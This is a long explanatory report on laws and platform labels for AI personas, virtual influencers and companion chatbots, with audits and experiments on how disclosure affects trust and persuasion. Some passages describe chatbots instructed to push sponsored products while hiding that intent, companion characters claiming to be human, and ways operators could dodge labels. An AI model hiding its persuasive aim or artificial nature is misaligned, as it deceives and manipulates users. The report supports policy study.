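From July 2027, AI companions in California will by default have to stop after a child has used them for one hour continuously or two hours in a day. Only a parent can change those limits. If a parent does, the company must repeat the notice that the companion is not human "periodically", but the act does not define the interval.

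SB 243's extra protections for minors apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, so a company that never asks about age may owe minors nothing extra. SB 1119 requires companies either to determine users' ages, mainly from information that operating systems and app stores pass on, or to give everyone the protections for children. If Mara's owner did not check ages, adults in California would also receive periodic notices, and the table's count of "0 or 1" would be too low.

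The three-hour interval matters less for people who talk to a companion often but briefly. A subscriber who has six ten-minute conversations with Mara in one day would never reach three hours. New York would require one notice that day, while Washington would require six because it requires one at the start of every interaction. New York's definitions do not specify how long a pause must be before a new interaction begins, so a company could try to restart the three-hour count whenever a subscriber took a break.

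Wongbandue's entire transcript was about a thousand words long, so a reminder due after three hours might never have appeared. Neither New York's law nor SB 243 was in force when he died, and he lived in New Jersey.

### What a missing notice can cost

New York's Attorney General can ask a court to stop a violation and impose civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1703*. If Mara's owner left out the notice for 30 days, the maximum penalty would be $450,000, compared with the $56,000 it might owe in New York for leaving the synthetic performer label off 12 videos.

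Under SB 243, people can sue if a violation has injured them. They can recover their lawyers' fees and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a court counted each missing notice in the seven-hour conversation as a violation, a minor who showed an injury could recover at least $3,000. Feeling deceived might not count as an injury. Money spent on creams because of the deception would be a stronger basis for a claim.

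Under SB 1119, from July 2027, a child who suffers actual harm because of a missing notice can recover only actual damages, not the $1,000 minimum. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Public prosecutors can seek larger sums, up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. For a negligent failure to notify 200 children, the maximum would be $1 million.

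Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* reports that private individuals will be able to sue there as well.

### Advertising inside a companion chat

These notices do not have to disclose to adults that the company selling the creams decides what Mara recommends. Any requirement to disclose this has to come from the general rules on advertising and endorsements.

From July 2027, SB 1119 also requires companies to clearly and conspicuously label any advertising they show to a child in a companion service. If Mara answered a 15-year-old's message about acne by promoting a cream, her owner would be wise to label the recommendation as an advertisement rather than rely on the "AI" notice. The act does not define advertising, so the owner might argue that a recommendation the child had asked for was not advertising.

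### The FTC's study of seven companies

The FTC opened a study of AI companions in September 2025, focusing on children and teenagers. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing a company of breaking the law.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to respond. It required them to describe every way they make or plan to make money from a companion, including subscriptions, advertisements, in-app purchases and the sale of user data, and to report monthly revenue from each source by age group. They also had to disclose any connection they had found between income and how much people use the product, and their plans for making conversations longer or more frequent.

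The FTC asked the companies what they disclose to users, and where, when and how prominently they disclose it. Its list of topics includes the companion's features and limitations, how the company uses personal information, and whether anyone has paid for the companion's replies or recommendations. The list has no separate item for telling users that the companion is not human, though a company could report that as a feature or limitation. The FTC also asked what companies infer from conversations and how they use those inferences. The answers could therefore reveal much about sponsorship and psychological tuning, which the state notices do not disclose.

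The order also requires data on how long people talk to companions, including the median session length and the length that only 5% of sessions exceed. If the second figure were two hours, for example, a reminder that appears after three hours would be shown in fewer than one session in 20.

The senators who wrote about Wongbandue objected to the study's age groups. The FTC asked for data on several groups of younger users but put everyone aged 25 or older into one group, so the figures will not show differences between 26-year-olds and 76-year-olds. The senators asked the agency to study older adults and people with disabilities as well.

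The report had not appeared by late June 2026, when FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex that he expected to release it "sometime next year". Such studies usually take about five years, he said, but the FTC had chosen only a few companies so that this one would go faster. He also wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement cases. The companies' answers may show what consumers expect from a companion, which could help with those cases.

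### Bills in Congress and China's draft rules

In April 2026, the US Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bipartisan bill to keep children and teenagers off companion chatbots. MLex reported that committee members expected it to have difficulty becoming law, since the full Senate and the House would still have to pass it. The ban would make notices for minors unnecessary wherever companies managed to enforce it.

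The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, combined such a ban with notices for everyone else. The original version would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes after that. An adult who talked with Mara for seven hours would receive 14 notices, compared with three under New York's law.

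China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. Under the draft, companies would have to tell users clearly that they are interacting with AI, and remind them with a pop-up when they first use the service or log in again. Companies would also have to show a pop-up suggesting a break after two hours of continuous use. The final rules may differ.

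The draft also calls for a reminder when the company detects signs that a user is becoming too dependent on the service. This reminder could reach someone who has many conversations that are each too short to trigger a three-hour notice. But the company would have to analyse users' behaviour to know when to send it, and could use the same analysis to find the users most likely to follow Mara's advice.

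## How platforms label AI personas and penalise unlabelled ones

Most people who see Mara's videos will find them on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. These platforms have their own labelling rules, which apply even where no law requires a label. They can enforce these rules without going to court, by recommending an account to fewer people.

The EU's AI Act does not require platforms to label content they only distribute. However, the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health, and lists prominent marking of realistic synthetic content as one possible measure. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) points out that this measure covers synthetic content regardless of the technique used to make it. It could therefore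 include Miquela's early computer-generated pictures, which fall outside the AI Act's labelling rule.

### Labels on posts and labels on accounts

A post label describes how someone made a single picture or video. Hill writes in *Instagram tests an ‘AI creator’ badge and leaves it up to creators* that Instagram's "AI info" label, for example, only suggests that someone "may" have used an AI tool to create or edit the post. Like the small print in the Guess advertisement, the label leaves open whether the person shown is real.

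An account label describes the profile as a whole, so it can make clear that the person shown does not exist. It also covers older posts and pictures whose files contain no trace of AI. Many people see posts without opening the profile, so Instagram shows its account label beside the account name on posts and Reels (its short videos) too, according to Lindsey Gamble's *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*.

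### Self-declaration, metadata and detection

A label can come from the operator, from information in the file, or from software that judges the content.

Self-declaration depends on operators' honesty, and those trying to deceive people have the least reason to declare anything. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found half a dozen synthetic influencers with about a million Instagram followers between them. Most of the Instagram accounts did not disclose that the women were synthetic. They attracted attention with fake pictures of the women with celebrities, one of which received over 3.2 million likes. All but one of the influencers had a profile on Fanvue, where people can pay for explicit pictures.

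Metadata is information that an AI tool writes into a file when it generates a picture or video. A platform can read it during upload and add a label without asking the operator. The best-known format is Content Credentials, from the industry coalition C2PA.

This method fails if the tool adds no metadata, if the platform looks for a different format, or if the metadata gets lost on the way. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Platforms also remove metadata themselves. In a Washington Post test described by the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the Content Credentials on an AI-generated video. Rijsbosch and colleagues found in September 2026 that platforms still removed most such information, although watermarks detectable by Google's and OpenAI's tools survived.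 Someone who downloads one of Mara's videos and uploads it elsewhere may therefore get an unlabelled copy. The EU rule requiring machine-readable marks makes files more likely to start out with them, but it does not require platforms to keep them.

Automated detection software estimates from the content whether AI made it, even if neither the operator nor the AI tool has marked it. YouTube introduced such a system in May 2026. Because the system can make mistakes, YouTube lets creators remove the labels it adds, but not labels based on more reliable signals such as metadata. This is fairer to people whose real videos look artificial, but it also lets dishonest operators remove correct labels.

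In *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Gao and colleagues examined the policies of 40 platforms in spring 2025 and found that only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, had an appeal process for human-made content mislabelled as AI-generated.

People also find AI content hard to detect. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, three of the study's researchers independently examined the same 50 posts and agreed 74% of the time on whether, and to what extent, the content was synthetic. Of the 500 posts in the full sample, five had a platform's AI label even though the researchers had classed them as unclear or showing no signs of AI.

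### Instagram's change from "AI info" to "AI-generated profile"

Meta first labelled posts "Made with AI" in 2024. It changed the wording to "AI info" that July, after photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs with minor edits. The new wording was less likely to misdescribe those photographs, but it gave viewers less information when the person shown was invented.

In May 2026, Instagram added a voluntary "AI creator" account label, with the explanation "This profile posts content that was generated or modified with AI." Instagram promised that choosing the label would not affect recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label*. But if a post also qualified for the vaguer "AI info" label, that label replaced "AI creator" on the post. "AI creator" was also ambiguous, because it could describe a human artist who works with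 AI.

Meta introduced the label while facing criticism from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its content decisions. Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels* reports that the Board objected to Meta's reliance on voluntary disclosure for high-risk synthetic media. The Board was concerned with deepfakes, but virtual influencers can also go unlabelled when disclosure is voluntary.

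On August 31, 2026, Instagram renamed its label for AI personas to "AI-generated profile" and introduced a penalty for leaving it off. According to the announcement, quoted in Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*, a profile needs the label if the person it features "was generated or substantially created with AI". People who only use AI to edit photos or help with captions do not need it. Instagram said users "don't like seeing a profile that seems human" and learning later that the person is artificial.

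Mara's account clearly needs the label. Miquela's might not if her operators still used only conventional computer graphics, because the rule refers to AI. An account that posts AI-generated landscapes does not need one, and TechSpot criticises the rule for not covering such accounts.

When Instagram detects an unlabelled profile, it notifies the operator. The operator can check the Account Status page to see whether the profile can no longer be recommended in places such as Reels and Explore, where users find accounts they do not yet follow. An operator can restore eligibility by adding the label, or appeal if Instagram has made a mistake. Net Influencer's report does not explain how Instagram detects these profiles. Instagram has to judge whether the person who appears throughout the profile is real, and metadata in one picture would not be enough, because a human creator may also post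 an AI-generated picture.

Operators who add the label themselves keep their normal distribution. *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the label also comes with a description noting that the account's images may feature AI-generated characters.

The label still leaves much undisclosed. Net Influencer mentions a WIRED investigation into more than two dozen apparently AI-generated men whose accounts promoted a dating app called Goose. Some of the accounts sent private messages asking people to sign up. An "AI-generated profile" label would not have revealed who was paying for the accounts or whether a person or an AI system was writing the messages.

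### Rules at TikTok, YouTube and X

Instagram applies its profile rule in addition to its rules for individual posts. The table compares four platforms' post rules, as Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded them in August 2026.

| Platform | What creators must label | How the platform adds labels itself | Where the label appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not images | Signals from Meta's AI tools and industry-standard signals | On the post, or only in its description |
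| TikTok | AI-generated or significantly edited content with realistic-looking scenes or people | TikTok's own AI effects and Content Credentials | On the post |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI has generated or meaningfully altered | YouTube's own AI tools, Content Credentials and an internal detection system | On the video, or only in its description |
| X | Nothing, although X prohibits some synthetic media | X does not disclose its methods | On the post |

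Mara's 12 videos need a label on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. A still picture of her needs one on TikTok but not under Instagram's rule for posts. This is a large gap because many virtual influencers publish photographs on Instagram. Instagram's profile rule partly closes this gap.

Viewers have to click once or twice to find a label in the description, so they may miss it, and it would probably not meet the FTC's "clear and conspicuous" standard. TikTok's labels are less uniform because creators can use a clear caption, watermark or sticker instead of the platform's own label.

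When YouTube announced its disclosure rule in November 2023, it warned that creators who repeatedly failed to disclose could have videos removed or lose their share of advertising revenue. In spring 2025, Gao and colleagues found that only a few platforms did more about undisclosed AI content than add the missing label.

### Labels on paid advertisements

Platforms treat advertisements differently from posts on a persona's own account. Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule* reports that Meta began automatically labelling AI-generated advertisements on Facebook and Instagram on June 1, 2026. Its systems scan every advertisement, including those made with other companies' tools, and advertisers cannot opt out. Google added a "How this ad was made" panel to Search, YouTube and its Discover feed on July 9.

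If Mara's owner pays Instagram to show one of her videos, Meta scans the video whether or not the owner declares anything. An unpaid post of the same video on Mara's account falls under the rules for posts and profiles.

Mara's owner should not rely on these labels to comply with New York's or California's law, because a general notice that AI helped make an advertisement does not disclose that the performer is synthetic. A panel that viewers have to open would also be a poor substitute for a conspicuous label.

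### Spotify's AI Persona badge

In summer 2026, the music streaming service Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles that do not represent a real person, and listeners began to see it in mid-September. The badge concerns the artist's public identity, including the name and pictures, so an invented singer with a photorealistic face needs one. How the music was made does not matter, so a human singer who uses AI to compose does not need the badge.

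Artists can declare an AI persona, and Spotify also reviews profiles that have reached a certain audience size. It notifies the artists it badges and lets them appeal or declare the persona themselves. Listeners who tap the badge can see whether the artist or Spotify disclosed the persona. The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles* adds that the badge reads "Likely AI Persona" when Spotify applies it, since the reviewers may be wrong.

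By October 20, Spotify had put AI persona badges on thousands of profiles, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). The company conceded that AI detection has limitations and will get harder. A partial alternative is its "Verified by Spotify" badge, which marks real human artists. More than 99% of the artists listeners actively search for are already verified. If such a badge becomes common enough, listeners may doubt artists who lack it, even when Spotify has not detected an AI persona.

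The main difference between Spotify and Instagram is that Spotify limits recommendations even for artists who declare an AI persona. By default, it leaves badged personas out of both its editorial and its algorithmic recommendations, whether the artist declared the persona or Spotify detected it, although listeners who follow a persona may still get its music recommended. On Instagram, only profiles that fail to add the label lose recommendations.

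### How often labels are missing

Researchers have measured missing labels in two ways. Some upload AI-generated content themselves, so they know that every item should get a label. Others examine posts that are already online, which is more realistic but requires them to judge which posts are synthetic.

In its first upload test, published in October 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. In a second test, in March 2026, Instagram labelled 15 of 105 items, TikTok about a third and YouTube roughly half, while LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%. Indicator found that labelling depended partly on the device used to upload the file.

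The September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues resembles Mara's situation more closely. They asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down a street and uploaded the results from an empty account without declaring that they were AI-generated. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads, although 15 of the 17 original files contained machine-readable signals.

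| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | Roughly half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Instagram may have improved less than it appears, because Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the later test was small. Labelling depended heavily on the tool. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini, but only TikTok labelled either of the two files from the video and image generator Kling AI, and it labelled just the video. An operator who wanted to avoid labels could run the same test and choose a tool accordingly.

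Platforms do worse with posts that are already circulating. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), the non-profit AI Forensics found that 58% of the AI content in its first TikTok sample and 41% in its second had no label. Instagram had labelled three of 13 synthetic posts. A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts with search terms such as "war", "celebrity" and "woman", and identified 43 deepfakes in the part they examined by hand. Platforms had labelled 14 (33%). The true share may be lower, because the researchers counted only content with clear signs of being synthetic and may have missed the most convincing examples.

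None of these audits measures how many virtual influencers lack a label. The closest evidence is a 2025 study of automated AI accounts on TikTok, summarised by Rijsbosch and colleagues. Fewer than half of the accounts' posts had any disclosure, and TikTok itself had labelled only 1%. The effect of Instagram's profile rule is also unknown, because the 2026 audit used posts collected the week Instagram announced it.

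### When hiding pays

This example uses illustrative numbers to show how the penalties affect an operator's choice. Suppose Mara's account gets 100,000 views a month, 60,000 of them through recommendations, and a label makes each view worth 10% less to her owner. The table shows the account's monthly value under each platform's rule, counting one unlabelled view as 1.

| What happens | Instagram's rule | Spotify's rule |
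|---|---|---|
| The owner adds the label | 90,000 | 36,000 |
| The owner hides it and escapes detection | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The owner hides it and the platform finds out at once | 40,000 | 36,000 |

On Instagram, an owner who successfully hides that a persona is AI gains 10,000 compared with labelling it, but hiding risks 60,000 in lost recommendations. Hiding is therefore worthwhile if the chance of detection that month is below 10,000 ÷ 60,000, or about 17%. If the label did not reduce the value of a view, hiding would gain nothing. AI Forensics found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok, but it compared different posts, not the same post with and without a label.

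The threshold rises if the owner can regain her recommendations quickly. Suppose she adds the label one week after detection and they are restored immediately. She then loses 15,000 in the first week and 7,500 over the next three, because the remaining 75,000 views are each worth 10% less. Hiding would now benefit her whenever the chance of detection was below 10,000 ÷ 22,500, or about 44%. Restoring recommendations quickly is fair to people who misunderstood the rule, but it also reduces the penalty for waiting until Instagram sends a notice.

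Under Spotify's rule, the owner in this calculation never does worse by hiding that her persona is AI-generated. If the persona is detected, she is left with the same 36,000 she would have had by declaring it from the start, and she keeps her recommendations until then. To change that, Spotify would have to treat undeclared personas more harshly than declared ones. Its present policy rewards honesty only slightly, by showing listeners who disclosed the persona.

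The real chance of detection is hard to estimate. A 33% chance of spotting each of Mara's 12 videos would give Instagram a chance of over 99% of spotting at least one, but only if the chances were independent. They are not, because an operator who has found a way to avoid detection can use it for every video. Instagram may also label a single video without concluding that the whole profile features an artificial person. The calculation also leaves out legal penalties, which could make hiding a bad choice for a skincare company with a reputation to protect. Penalties matter less to an anonymous operator whom regulators cannot find.

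### What companion apps show their users

Companies that run companion apps already know that a machine is replying, so they do not have to detect AI personas. However, the character can contradict the app's AI notice by claiming to be human.

Meta labels its AI characters as AI in the chat. When it launched its character-making tool, it also promised to label replies from AI versions of real creators, which can answer followers' messages on the creators' behalf. But a label does not prevent a character from claiming to be real, and the internal rules that Horwitz obtained in 2025 did not restrict such claims.

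Character.AI puts a more explicit notice in every chat. In December 2024, after a lawsuit over a teenager's death, the company described a disclaimer that characters are not real people and that users should treat what the characters say as fiction. It also announced extra warnings for characters whose names include words such as "therapist" or "doctor", and a notification after an hour of use. The notice does not prevent characters from claiming to be real people. Users write most of the characters, and many are supposed to be human, so a character that makes this claim may be following its description.

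Replika advertises itself as an AI companion, so its users are less likely to think a human is typing. But Reuters reported in June 2022 that the company received messages almost every day from users who believed their companion was sentient. An "AI" label does not correct that belief, because someone can know that a companion is a program and still think it has feelings.

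## What happens when people are told a persona is artificial

Even an accurate label can protect someone only if they notice it, understand it, and remember it while taking in the rest of the message. They must then use it in judging the message and act on that judgement. People may notice a label without changing what they buy, so it matters which step an experiment measured.

### Noticing, understanding and remembering

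Whether people notice a disclosure depends heavily on its design. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested advertisements in a chatbot's answers, marked with a disclosure modelled on the one in Google's search results. Twenty-seven participants noticed the disclosure, four clicked on it to learn more, and the remaining 29 did neither. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reported much better results with a card before the chat and a banner that stayed on the screen. Afterwards, 97.8% of the people who saw this AI label recalled it.

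People who recall a label may not have learned anything from it. In the same experiment, 29.5% of the people who had seen no label remembered one anyway, probably because almost everyone had realised they were talking to a chatbot.

The wording of a disclosure affects what people understand. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes a small pilot study in which researchers interviewed 18- to 30-year-olds about video advertisements. The interviewees trusted advertisements "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones, which they found cheap and lazy. On Mara's videos, the first wording would allow viewers to believe that a real woman had been filmed. Advertisers therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer label.

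### The persuasion knowledge model

Research on disclosure often relies on the persuasion knowledge model. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people gradually learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge to cope with persuasion. Someone who enjoys a post about a holiday and then realises that a hotel paid for it may see the whole post differently. They may discount its claims, argue against them or think less of its author. Coping with persuasion doesn't have to mean resisting it, so they may also decide they want to stay at the hotel.

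Later researchers separated two kinds of persuasion knowledge, recognising that something is advertising and understanding that it is meant to change what one thinks or buys. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 57 data sets with 278,791 respondents. Recognising the advertising helped people remember the brand but did not change their opinion of it. Understanding the intent lowered their opinion, with a standardised effect of −0.33, where 0 means no relationship. The disclosures themselves lowered it by only 0.08 on the same scale, which suggests that many did little to help people understand the intent, although disclosures that mentioned the intent did more.

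Overall, sponsorship disclosures made people rate the message or its source as less credible and view the brand less favourably, but had no significant effect on what people intended to do, such as buy the product.

A sponsorship label also adds little when people already expect advertising. In an experiment in *This post is sponsored*, the word "Sponsored" made people draw on what they knew about persuasion when a celebrity had published the post, but not when the brand had. The label on Mara's videos should therefore matter more to viewers who take her for an independent woman than to those who know a skincare company owns her.

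An "AI-generated" label contains no information about selling, so under the persuasion knowledge model it should cause resistance only if people infer from it that someone is trying to influence them. The label could still put people off for other reasons, such as dislike of AI or disappointment that the persona isn't a real person.

### Labels on virtual influencers

Disappointment seems to play a part in how people react to disclosure. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with over 1.8 million consumers, in which researchers varied how human a virtual influencer looked and whether consumers were told it was AI. Influencers that looked more human attracted more engagement. Disclosure reduced link clicks and the number of times people watched at least three seconds of video, especially when the influencer was highly realistic.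 In a follow-up online experiment, the researchers traced this drop in engagement to violated expectations, which caused negative feelings.

The effect reversed among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before. In that group, realistic influencers with a disclosure attracted more engagement than less human-looking ones.

A label would therefore harm Mara's owner more than it would harm the operator of a cartoon character, because more viewers would otherwise mistake Mara for a real woman. The result could also help the FTC show that hiding that a persona is artificial affects consumers' decisions, but a click is only an early step towards a purchase.

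A commercial study had a different result. According to EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers*, the research company MediaScience tested four label designs on video advertisements with 900 US respondents, and none significantly reduced brand choice, liking for the advertisement or attitudes towards the brand. The two results may be compatible, because people scrolling through a feed can leave within three seconds, whereas participants in a test usually watch what the researchers show them. A label on an AI-generated advertisement may also be less surprising than learning that an influencer does not exist.

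Two meta-analyses compare virtual influencers with human ones, but neither compares labelled virtual influencers with unlabelled ones. *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (Chu, Looi and Liu, 2026), which covers 46 experiments, found that people had less favourable attitudes towards virtual influencers and their messages, but that their intentions and behaviour were about the same as with human influencers. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social media influencers*, which covers 135 experiments on influencers of all kinds, found human influencers more effective. In the first analysis, the differences were negligible for influencers with many followers, so a label might matter less for an established persona like Lu than for a new one.

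### Chatbots that make sales calls

*Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues, found a much larger effect of disclosure. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

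The loss was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call. But a late disclosure would break the EU's rule for chatbots, and the call might still count as deceptive under US law.

Later research has found smaller effects. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers, in which a chatbot made calls for a truck-sharing platform. Drivers were around 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed its identity at the start. The two experiments are not directly comparable, since one chatbot was selling something and the other was offering work. Adding the interjections and filler words of human speech improved the results, even when the chatbot had disclosed that it was artificial. Mara's owner could do the same in a voice chat by opening with a clear notice and then having her hesitate and laugh like a person.

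Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from two decades of experiments, covering 76,142 people, to look for a trend in how consumers respond to AI. The average effect was −0.21 in Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect of this size small. The average was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for studies from 2020 onwards, according to the team's data analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*. In the newer studies, people no longer judged AI less favourably, but they still felt worse about it (−0.17) and were less inclined to act on it (−0.19).

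The effects behind these averages vary widely, and a new study could plausibly find strong dislike of AI or a clear preference for it. Only 21 of the 440 effects come from field settings, and the newest studies date from 2023. The averages therefore do not show how much sales would drop if someone repeated Luo and colleagues' experiment today.

### The loss of trust after disclosure

People and companies that admit to using AI can lose trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) examined this across a range of tasks and professions. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed AI use, and investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed it.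 People who often used AI reacted the same way.

The researchers also found that trust falls further when someone else exposes the use of AI than when the user discloses it, according to the University of Arizona. This gives a skincare company a reason to label Mara as artificial even where a platform is unlikely to notice a missing label. But the researchers studied real people and firms that use AI, and viewers may react differently to an invented woman.

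*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news articles, found that detailed disclosures reduced trust but one-line disclosures did not. Both kinds made readers check the sources more often, and about two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. A loss of trust can also be useful if it makes people examine a claim that needs checking.

The effect of a label also depends on what people think they are seeing around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people saw identical, human-written Airbnb profiles labelled as written by AI or by a human. The AI label lowered trust only when participants believed that some profiles were written by AI and others by humans. Instagram users see both human and artificial personas every day, so labels may affect trust more there than in an app where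 every character is artificial.

### Trusting the source and believing the message

People can think less of a source and still accept its advice. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people considered an adviser less competent once they knew it was AI, but rated its advice just as highly and were equally willing to use or share it. In another experiment, participants judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by AI, though these ratings do not show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

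In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans before and after each read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Some were told that an expert AI model had written the argument, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

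The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the margin of error makes an effect of more than about two points unlikely. Only 31% of participants who saw no label thought that AI was the author, so the label did give people new information, and nearly all of those who saw it believed it. Older people were a partial exception, reacting more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

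These messages relied on evidence and included no face or personal story. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound more human, so their result may not apply when Mara says a serum cleared her skin. It is more applicable when she lists the results of a clinical trial.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosure in a conversation rather than on a fixed text. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure and another saw an AI label in the EU's design. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

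Support rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and only 6.3 points in the group that saw the chatbot's instructions. People in that group were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, argued back more and thought the campaign's methods less acceptable. The persuasion knowledge model predicts this, because only that group learned about the chatbot's intent. The experiment cannot separate the effect of learning the chatbot's aim from the effect of learning that it was instructed to hide that aim. The effect of showing the instructions may also weaken as people get used to such disclosures.

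### Disclosing that a chatbot is selling something

Experiments with products are less encouraging. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so people choosing by chance would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

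| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

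The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A modest effect is possible, but most people who were shown them still chose a sponsored book. Many also failed to identify the promoted books, although the labels were right beside them. The researchers suspect that participants did not connect the word "Sponsored" with bias in the chatbot's advice. If so, people noticed the label but did not use it to judge the recommendations.

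Participants could swap their book for a dollar. After learning the true purpose of the experiment, about 5% of those who had talked to a persuading chatbot switched from keeping the book to taking the dollar. The change was just as large among people who had seen the labels from the start. But the sponsored books were no worse than the others, so people had little reason to resist a good sales pitch.

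In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

Disclosing intent halved a political chatbot's influence, but disclosing a commercial interest had little effect in either of the other experiments. This may be because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted the chatbot's instructions, which were more specific and more alarming than the word "Sponsored". A similar notice in Mara's chat would quote the company's instructions about when to recommend its creams. People may also hold chatbots that sell things to a lower standard than those that discuss politics.

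### Attachment to something users know is software

Labeling a persona as artificial can only correct the belief that it is human, and most users of companion apps don't believe that. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of the people in every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, including those who saw no label. People still become attached to AI companions, as Replika's users did.

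The most detailed evidence on this comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured emotional dependence by asking participants how much they felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it.

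Participants knew without being told that ChatGPT was software. Their dependence on it was low on average, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. But people who spent more time with it each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and they socialised less with other people.

The trial does not establish that heavy use caused these problems, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, and lonely people may have talked more. OpenAI's paper on the project, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), shows that the questions fixed in advance concerned the type of voice and conversation, not the time spent. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion app. People who seek out a companion may become attached more easily than people paid to talk to ChatGPT.

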